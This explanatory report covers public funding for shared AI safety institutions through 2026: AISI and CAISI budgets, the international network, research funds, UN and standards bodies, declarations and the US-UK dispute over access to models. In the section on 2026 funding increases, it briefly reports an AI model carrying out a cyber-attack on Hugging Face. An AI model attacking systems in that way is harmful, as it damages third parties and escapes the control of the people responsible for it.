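# How long will governments keep funding shared AI safety institutions?

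## Which AI safety institutions are shared, and how are they paid for?

A shared AI safety institution is a body or programme whose evaluations, standards, research or scientific assessments serve several countries, even if only one country pays for it. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two national institutes in November 2023. Ministers had begun to worry that the most capable AI models could help people mount cyber-attacks or build biological weapons, or could escape human control. By late 2026 there was also a network of such institutes, an international scientific report, a research fund and a United Nations panel. Two older standards committees had also taken up AI.

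Nearly all shared AI safety institutions depend on spending decisions that a government can reverse within a few years, and it is unclear how long the major powers will keep paying. Two theories are relevant. According to hegemonic stability theory, open and stable international arrangements depend on one dominant state to supply or enforce them. Burden-sharing theory consists of economic models of how states divide the cost of a good that they all enjoy. Applying either theory requires knowing what kind of good these institutions produce and how the money reaches them.

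### Public goods and ways of paying for them

A public good is something people can use without paying for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Suppose a British government laboratory finds a way to strip the safeguards from a model used in a hundred countries, and the developer fixes the flaw. All hundred countries are safer, including those that did not fund the laboratory, and protecting one does not reduce the protection of the others. Published test methods and papers on how to make AI systems follow their instructions are public goods too. The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a similar reason for joining an international appeal in September 2026. He said the risks cross borders, so the safeguards need cooperation.

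However, an evaluation is a public good only to the extent that whoever holds the results chooses to share them. A government that has measured how much a model helps someone make a pathogen has good reason to keep the details to itself or a few allies. Most countries then benefit only indirectly, if the developer acts on the finding. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as released by the Government of the Netherlands, the governments and companies that met in Paris in November 2026 agreed to publish only the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations.

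Free riding means benefiting from a public good while paying nothing, or less than the benefit justifies. In an invented example, a testing programme costs £10 million a year and is worth £15 million to the country that runs it and £3 million to each of ten others. The first country comes out ahead even if it pays the whole bill, so it runs the programme, and the other ten get £30 million of benefit for free. This becomes a problem if a new government in the first country decides that the programme is worth only £8 million to its own citizens. That government then has reason to stop funding it, although the programme is still worth £38 million to the eleven countries together.

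States can support an institution abroad, or one they hold in common, in several ways:

- An assessed contribution is a payment that membership of an organisation obliges a state to make, set by an agreed formula.
- A voluntary contribution is one that a state may make, change or stop at will.
- An earmarked contribution carries a restriction: the funder limits it to a stated purpose.
- An in-kind contribution is support other than money, such as model access, computing power, staff or a secretariat.

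These labels can overlap. If a foreign ministry gives a research fund money for one line of research, its contribution is both voluntary and earmarked.

Most public money for AI safety fits none of the four. A government pays its own officials from its own budget, and foreigners happen to benefit from their work. Legally, this is domestic spending, and no other state has a claim on it.

### The national institutes

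*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the seven jurisdictions that had such bodies by October 2024. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as technical government bodies that deal only with the safety of advanced AI and have no power to regulate. All three mainly tested what models can do in areas such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse. They also did research, helped with standards and connected governments with industry.

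The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute two months later. British taxpayers fund AISI through the budget of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its evaluations help developers correct their models, which benefits users everywhere. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI will also publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. For countries without their own institute, Burnham's offer amounts to an in-kind contribution from the UK, with no stated duration.

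Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models and develops voluntary guidelines. Its funding depends on appropriations, through which a legislature releases money for a year, rather than authorisations, which only permit or recommend an amount. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). NIST also runs a consortium through which companies and universities give advice on measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium started in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280, but that NIST has released no records of its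 meetings or results. Without those records, the value of the advice is hard to judge.

Both institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed AISI in February 2025 and said the new name reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and serious crime. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He said that others had used regulation and censorship under the guise of national security, and that the centre would support American innovation while checking commercial systems against security standards. FedScoop interpreted the US change as a turn away from safety. About a year later NIST also removed the word from its consortium's name, following a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, though one of the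 consortium's six new task groups deals with chemical and biological security. The US centre may since have changed its name again. The Associated Press called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in a report of 30 November 2026, but when and why the name changed is unclear.

The institutes' names are a poor guide to their funding. The UK dropped "safety" from its institute's name before the US did, but the UK institute has a far larger budget.

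The European Union's AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. Araujo and colleagues described its mandate as much broader and stronger than those of the British, American and Japanese institutes. It also evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU in meetings with the other institutes. Its money comes from the EU budget, to which the 27 member states contribute largely according to national income. A member state that dislikes the AI Office can't withhold its share for that reason, so the office comes closer than any other evaluator to being funded by assessed contributions.

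The remaining institutes are smaller or less transparent. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 under the government's science and technology council. Singapore gave the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre. Canada promised C$50 million in 2024. France had an AI Evaluation Center by 2024, and in January 2025 it linked several existing agencies under the name INESIA without creating a new legal entity. South Korea and Australia have since added institutes. Each institute is funded mainly by its national government, but Araujo and colleagues marked the amounts for the Japanese and French bodies, and the current amount for Singapore's, as unclear. They left China out of the seven because its AI Safety Network, a grouping of research organisations, had little visible government involvement.

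### The Network, and what withdrawal can mean

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network runs joint testing exercises in which several institutes run the same tests on the same model, partly in different languages, and compare results. These exercises help members check their own methods, and countries outside the Network can use whatever the members publish.

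The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has no common budget under its founding documents. The mission statement that members adopted in San Francisco sets no dues and creates no pooled fund. It describes a forum for technical experts, with work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries from all regions. The research money announced at the launch came as separate pledges from individual governments and foundations. Each institute pays for its own part in an exercise, and the member that organises the meetings contributes that work in kind. The United States was the first chair, and the UK later became coordinator. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and presented the new name as a better description of its technical work. By then neither the British nor the American institute had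 "safety" in its name.

Because the Network has no common budget, a government can withdraw support in different ways. It could leave the Network, which would make news but save almost no money, and its national institute could carry on testing and publishing as before. It could instead remain a member but cut its institute, so that membership would not change but the Network would lose much of what it has to share. Or it could keep both its membership and its institute but stop sharing results. Its spending would not change, and outsiders might need a year or more to notice that the reports had become thinner or stopped. This could be as bad for the other members as closing the institute, since the shared work is what they receive. Judging whether support is lasting therefore requires tracking membership, funding and output separately.

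### Research and scientific assessment

The Alignment Project is the closest thing the field has to a shared fund. AISI runs it to pay for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 the UK government said over £27 million was available and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). These figures don't measure how much researchers had spent by then. Grant-holders can also get computing power and mentoring from AISI's scientists.

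The project's backers are unusually mixed. They include the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Charitable funders and companies make up the rest, with £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. All the contributions are voluntary and earmarked for one programme with one purpose. The money goes to research teams, but anyone can use what they publish, including AI companies that gave nothing. The project shows that several governments will pay into a scheme that one of them runs, but it is too new to show whether they would do so again.

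The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About thirty countries nominate members of its advisory panel, and around a hundred experts contribute. The UK pays for the secretariat, which sits within AISI and organises the drafting and review. Finlay (2026) lists the work as UK-funded in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. The report is probably most useful to officials in states without their own institute, who get a reviewed summary of the science without hiring anyone to write it. Other countries lend names and expertise, which costs them little. The report is therefore a clear example of a good that many states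 use and one state supplies, and it depends on one item in the UK's budget.

In a parallel effort, all 193 United Nations member states set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution. The panel has 40 researchers from different disciplines and regions, and it published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. Governments discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva the following week. In September it added a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

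UN member states fund the regular budget through contributions assessed by formula, so they all share any of the panel's costs that fall on it. Voluntary gifts may cover other costs. The split between the two is unclear, but it affects how secure the panel's funding is, because a state can end a gift far more easily than it can escape an assessment. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, argued that the UK-funded report and similar efforts had worked largely in isolation, and that the UN panel should link up with the Network's institutes. That is reasonable, but a finance ministry looking for savings could also ask why it should support two global assessments of AI.

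### The standards committees

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, set up in 2017. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. National standards bodies, many of them private associations, pay membership fees to ISO and IEC. One of these bodies, the American National Standards Institute, provides the subcommittee's secretariat. Most of the experts who draft the standards work for companies, universities and public agencies, which keep paying their salaries while they take part. This staff time is the largest contribution, and much of it comes from industry.

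CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European standards organisations' committee on AI, is writing the technical standards that support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission requested these standards and also gives grants for European standardisation, while the Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat. Once the EU has formally recognised the standards, a company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. So the main beneficiaries are firms that sell in Europe, wherever they are based.

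Neither committee fits the definition of a public good perfectly, because ISO sells its standards and excludes readers who do not pay. Still, people who use a safer product benefit from the standard behind it without buying a copy.

### Two declarations in the autumn of 2026

In September and November 2026 two groups of governments asked for more shared testing and, in the first case, for a new institution.

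Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the first text at the United Nations on 21 September. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye
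- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission as signatories in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The difference may come from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed, or from a late addition, since the text stayed open for signature. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed at that point. They include the governments that pay for the two best-known evaluation institutes.

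The signatories want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Støre compared this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency has a treaty-like statute, inspectors and a regular budget that its members must fund. The September text has none of these. It is not binding and creates no agency, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It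 also pledges no money, even for wider access to evaluation, which would need funding.

The second text came out of a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted in Paris on 9 November. Sources disagree about who signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) gave the same six on the evening of 10 November. The Government of the Netherlands adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch list may really be a list of participants, because its nine countries are exactly the host and the eight countries whose leaders took part, according to the French presidency's statement as reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). But the Canadian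 page may rest on an earlier draft, since it lacks the word "verification" in a passage where both the Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include it. It is safe to assume that the six countries on both lists signed, but not that Britain did. That uncertainty matters because Britain pays for much of the existing work.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Canada lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

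The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, and to a public repository that could hold test protocols, benchmarks and results. They recognise a role for the Network in making methods and findings comparable between countries, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with reporting serious incidents. They do not propose a new testing agency. The repository would be a public good, open to every country whether or not it had signed, but the signatories don't name anyone to build or maintain it. They also commit no public money. The word "resources" appears once in the declaration, in a passage about how AI developers should staff and supervise their internal governance.

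## How has public money for these institutions changed since 2023?

Britain has promised its AI institute new money several times since 2023, while the United States has kept its centre's funding at about $10 million a year. In 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for a large increase for the American centre, but Congress had not decided on the request by the start of December. Several other governments have each promised a modest sum to start an institute.

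These amounts are easy to confuse because governments announce money at different stages. A US president requests a sum, and Congress may then appropriate more, less or nothing. British ministers often announce a total for several years, which sounds bigger than an annual budget, and a later government can revise it. Neither kind of figure shows how much an institute has spent. The table separates these stages. A US fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

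| Recipient | Date or year | Requested | Budget or appropriation for one year | Announced as a total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | – | – | £100m ($133m), initial funding |
| UK, AISI | Reported annual budget | – | £66m ($88m) | – |
| UK, AISI | 2025 | – | – | £240m ($319m) |
| UK, AISI | October 2026 Budget | – | – | £120m ($160m), additional |
| US, CAISI and its predecessor | Fiscal 2024 | – | $10m | – |
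| US, CAISI and its predecessor | Fiscal 2025 | – | $10m | – |
| US, CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | – | $10m ($11.0m in NIST's figures) | – |
| US, CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $28.0m | Stopgap funding only, to 11 December 2026 | – |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | 2024 federal budget | – | – | C$50m ($37m) over five years |
| Australia, AI Safety Institute | Late 2025 | – | – | A$29.9m ($19m) |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | 2022 | – | – | S$50m ($37m), before it took on the safety role |
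| India, "safe and trusted AI" programme | March 2024 | – | – | ₹204.6m ($2.5m) over five years |

The dollar figures are approximate and use constant exchange rates of $1.33 to the pound, $0.73 to the Canadian dollar, $0.65 to the Australian dollar, $0.74 to the Singapore dollar and 83 rupees to the US dollar.

Countries missing from the table may still fund this work. The EU's AI Office regulates as well as evaluates, so its total budget would overstate what it spends on testing. Japan and South Korea house their institutes in larger public agencies, whose staff and buildings they share. The members of China's AI Safety Network have their own budgets. Any figure for these would depend on which activities were counted.

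### Britain's four sums

The British figures can't be meaningfully added into a £526 million total, because one is an annual budget that the others may already include.

The first £100 million came in April 2023, seven months before the Bletchley Park summit. The government said the money would help Britain build and adopt safe AI, so the case for it was partly commercial from the start. When the taskforce became an institute that November, ministers said they would keep its funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. That was an unusually long promise for such a new body, but it was only a statement of intent, since Parliament votes on spending every year.

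Labour won the July 2024 general election and kept the institute. The next large figure, £240 million, dates from 2025, and the amount per year depends on how long it has to last. The 2025 Spending Review set departments' day-to-day budgets for the three years from 2026–27 to 2028–29. Spread over three years, £240 million would be £80 million a year, a real increase on £66 million, but over four years it would be £60 million a year, a small cut.

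The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which fits the lower figure better. Eight times the American budget of $10 million is $80 million, or about £60 million. If AISI were spending £80 million a year, the ratio would be nearly eleven to one. But "about one-eighth" is too imprecise to settle which figure is right, and journalists may have used an older budget.

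The effect of the £120 million in the October 2026 Budget also depends on how many years it covers. If AISI received all of it in one year on top of £66 million, its budget would almost triple, then fall steeply the next year unless ministers found more money. Spread over three years, the £120 million would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60 per cent.

### Why the American figure is both $10 million and $11 million

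CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over those three years, the presidency changed hands, the centre got a new name and mission, and inflation reduced what $10 million could buy.

The $10 million comes from the statement that congressional negotiators published to explain the fiscal 2026 spending act, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending. Negotiators set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, of which "up to" $10 million was for work through CAISI. NIST could therefore have spent less than $10 million on the centre and still have followed the instruction.

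The $11 million figure comes from NIST itself. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) used $11.0 million as the starting point for the increase requested for fiscal 2027. It did not explain why this is $1 million more than the congressional figure, a gap too large to be a rounding error. NIST may count some staff or overheads that the congressional figure leaves out, or it may add money from its general research budget. The $10 million figure is safer for comparisons over time because it has the same basis in all three years. The $11 million is the right base for measuring the requested increase because NIST calculated both in the same way.

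### The unfinished budget for fiscal 2027

The administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from about $11 million to $28 million, while cutting the overall budget of NIST, the agency that houses the centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) puts the request for all of NIST at $853.9 million, down from $1,847.1 million in fiscal 2026.

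That cut of more than half overstates the loss to NIST's own work, because the 2026 total includes $663 million for outside projects that members of Congress had added, much of it for building and research in their home states. Without those projects, the figures from Gates and Szakal show a cut of 28 per cent. The largest single cut would end a $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, would fall by 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI would get $17 million more, so the other laboratory programmes would lose about $132 million in total.

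CAISI is therefore protected in a shrinking budget, which shows that the administration wants the centre. The wider cuts could still cause it problems, because an evaluation centre relies on colleagues who work on cybersecurity, measurement and statistics. The request promises to protect several of these fields, including cybersecurity and measurement services, but a cut this large has to affect some staff. It also gives supporters of the other laboratories a reason to question CAISI's increase.

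The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the bill in a party-line vote on 13 May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod*, 2026). The committee kept the programme for small manufacturers and gave NIST about $1.3 billion, including $275 million for outside projects. In a summary of the bill, the committee's Democrats calculated that NIST's laboratory research and measurement programmes would get $725 million, excluding community projects. This would be a cut of $119 million and about $4 million less than the president had requested. NIST's summary of the House bill has no separate line for CAISI. If the House did give the centre its $28 million, the remaining laboratory programmes would get about 16 per cent less than in fiscal 2026.

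The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) acted much later, releasing the text of five spending bills, including the one that covers NIST, on 12 November. The text was a working draft for a committee session that had not yet taken place, and its heading was still dated June 2026. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, well above the request and well below the fiscal 2026 total. The summary lists artificial intelligence among several fields the money should support but gives no amount for CAISI, so the total doesn't show whether the senators accepted the centre's increase. They could reject most of the president's cuts to NIST and still leave the centre at $10 million.

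Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began, so it relied on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running while legislators negotiate. The law was signed on 2 September, lasts until 11 December and keeps funding largely at fiscal 2026 levels, according to the Congressional Research Service, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). At a rate of $10 million a year, those ten weeks of fiscal 2027 are worth about $2 million to CAISI. The centre can pay its current staff with that, but it would be taking a risk if it hired people expecting the other $18 million.

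Another temporary spending law looked likely in late November. Congress had not agreed on overall spending totals, and the White House was asking for exceptions in it, including one for munitions, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. An exception lets a programme spend at a higher rate before its regular budget passes, and would probably be the fastest way to give CAISI more money. Without one, each extension would hold the centre's funding at roughly its old level, even though the president has asked for more and even if no one in Congress votes against the increase.

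The new Congress may make the decision. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. But many of the Democrats' early promises were to investigate technology companies and the administration's links with them. A legislator who distrusts the administration might want a stronger CAISI, or might hesitate to give more money to a centre that the White House directs.

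That second concern has some basis. The centre's staff have recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. In April the centre's new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Its appropriation stayed at $10 million throughout, so other countries were receiving less from the centre for the same money.

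For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million. Congress refused and gave the agency $1.847 billion in total, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the final bill. Congress could likewise withhold the $28 million that the president wants to add.

### The sums compared with GDP

Relative to GDP, Britain spends about 60 times as much on AISI as the United States spends on CAISI. Britain's annual budget for AISI is $80 million in an economy of roughly $4 trillion, or about $20 for every $1 million of GDP. The United States, with an economy of roughly $30 trillion, spends about 33 cents for every $1 million.

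Canada falls between the two. Its C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year, or about $3 for every $1 million of GDP, which is around ten times the American rate.

Britain's share is far larger than America's, even under generous assumptions about American spending. The full $28 million would raise the American figure to about 93 cents. Counting the $55 million minimum for NIST's AI work, much of which is unrelated to testing advanced models, would raise it to $1.83, still less than a tenth of Britain's. CAISI would need about $600 million a year to match the British share.

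GDP is a crude measure of what a country ought to pay, though. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, and they pay for a lot of testing themselves. Other parts of the American government also do relevant work, including the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have expertise in nuclear weapons. British spending is also easier to see because ministers have concentrated it in one institute. These points make the true gap smaller than 60 to one, but they are unlikely to close it. The United States has the largest economy, yet it spends one of the smallest shares of GDP on public testing that others can use.

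### What came before the increases

The 2026 funding increases came in a year of alarming security incidents. The dates support the idea that these incidents prompted some political statements, but not that they prompted the American budget request.

In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyber-attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. The next day Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, told a House hearing that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work was. He estimated that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed at the hearing that CAISI could use more resources, mainly because people with the skills to test these models can earn far more in private companies.

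However, Obernolte had proposed the same $100 million in June, as an amendment to his bill to put CAISI on a statutory footing, and then withdrew it because no one yet knew what the centre would need. The administration's request for $28 million also came before the attack, which began more than three weeks after Gates and Szakal presented the request on 16 June. The attack may have increased support for the request, but it can't have prompted it.

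The administration's reasons were mostly about competition. In its budget presentation, NIST says the money would speed up AI innovation, spread American AI around the world and help the country dominate foreign competitors. It also lists tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and studies of advanced Chinese models and their weaknesses. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee similarly lists AI among the research fields it wants to support to make America more competitive. Neither NIST nor the committee justifies the spending by its value to other countries, so that value could disappear without anyone in Washington counting it as a loss.

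By early November, after the attack, Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks, but Congress had not given CAISI any new money. Some people expect CAISI's closer link to the president to bring it a bigger budget, according to the Associated Press.

Elections and summits don't explain the changes in funding well on their own either. Britain's first £100 million came before the first summit, although preparations for the summit gave ministers a reason to turn the taskforce into a permanent institute. Funding continued after changes of government in London and in Washington, where the appropriation stayed at $10 million.

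The British increase of October 2026 is the most likely to have been a response to the summer's events, because it came about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. But the timing is weak evidence, since the Treasury usually negotiates with departments for months before a Budget, and AISI might have received more money anyway. The American case will provide a somewhat clearer test. If Congress gives CAISI $28 million or less for fiscal 2027, the plan that existed in June is enough to explain the increase. A figure well above $28 million would suggest that something since June had changed legislators' minds, though the midterm elections would be as plausible a cause as the attack.

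## How much depends on access to models and on company support?

An evaluation institute needs access to models as well as funding, and American companies own most of the leading models. Even London-based Google DeepMind has an American parent. AISI tests these models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's roughly 100 employees had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested.

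Early access also helps a government warn people. About a week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, British ministers told companies in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that AISI had found the model substantially more capable of cyber-attacks than earlier ones. If a developer withholds a model, AISI may have no findings about it to give ministers, even with its full budget.

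### The dispute over British access

The US government can quickly cut off foreigners' access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls four days later.

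The department's power to do this is doubtful. Users reach these models remotely, and export control experts quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the regulations don't cover remote access. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that AISI had tested both models before release, so AISI probably lost less than ordinary users did.

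AISI's own difficulties began on 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to some American organisations. The Financial Times reported about a week later that AISI had not received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

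Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had withheld the model from Britain because Washington asked it to, but they had no confirmation, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models,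 and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard reported that an unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Publicly, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

If Anthropic received the request before 1 September, that would explain why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. But OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. The request could still be the reason if American officials had already finished reviewing Astra, or if OpenAI received the request later. There is good evidence that the request was made, but its connection to Mythos 5.1 is only plausible.

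The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it. Britain confirmed the reversal the next day, when Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Narayan spoke of working with Washington to "retain" it.

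Access to Gemini is weak evidence of a reversal, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The results AISI published on 1 December for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence. The model took just over five hours to complete a simulated attack on a company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, so AISI still had early access to OpenAI's models. It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, since Narayan didn't name every model it was testing.

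When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models, NDTV Profit reported. His caution seems right. Washington needed no new law to make the request, and Britain gained no legal right to the next model when Washington dropped it. The extra £120 million that AISI received later in October can pay for more testers, but it doesn't oblige American companies to give them models to test.

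A British law might help AISI a little in getting access to models. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Parliament could still make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to British customers.

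### CAISI's loss of influence

CAISI had access to models in 2026 but little influence over what the government did about them. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Claims Journal (2026). That month it also announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its existing partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

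Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the fullest account of CAISI's troubles. In April the White House removed CAISI's director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer links partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted the details of the three new testing agreements from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. None of this resulted from a budget cut, and Transformer counts a further $5 million in funding for CAISI for the year from a federal technology loan.

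The June order against Anthropic came from CAISI's own parent department, yet the centre seems to have had little influence on it. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models a few days earlier, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre also had only a minor role in that month's talks over GPT-5.6, when the administration asked OpenAI to limit the model's release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No law requires the companies or other parts of government to act on CAISI's findings.

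Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety work, so Transformer may favour a stronger CAISI. Its comparison of companies' safety documents is easier to check. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. But CAISI may report flaws privately. NIST (2025) said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made security improvements after joint research by CAISI and AISI.

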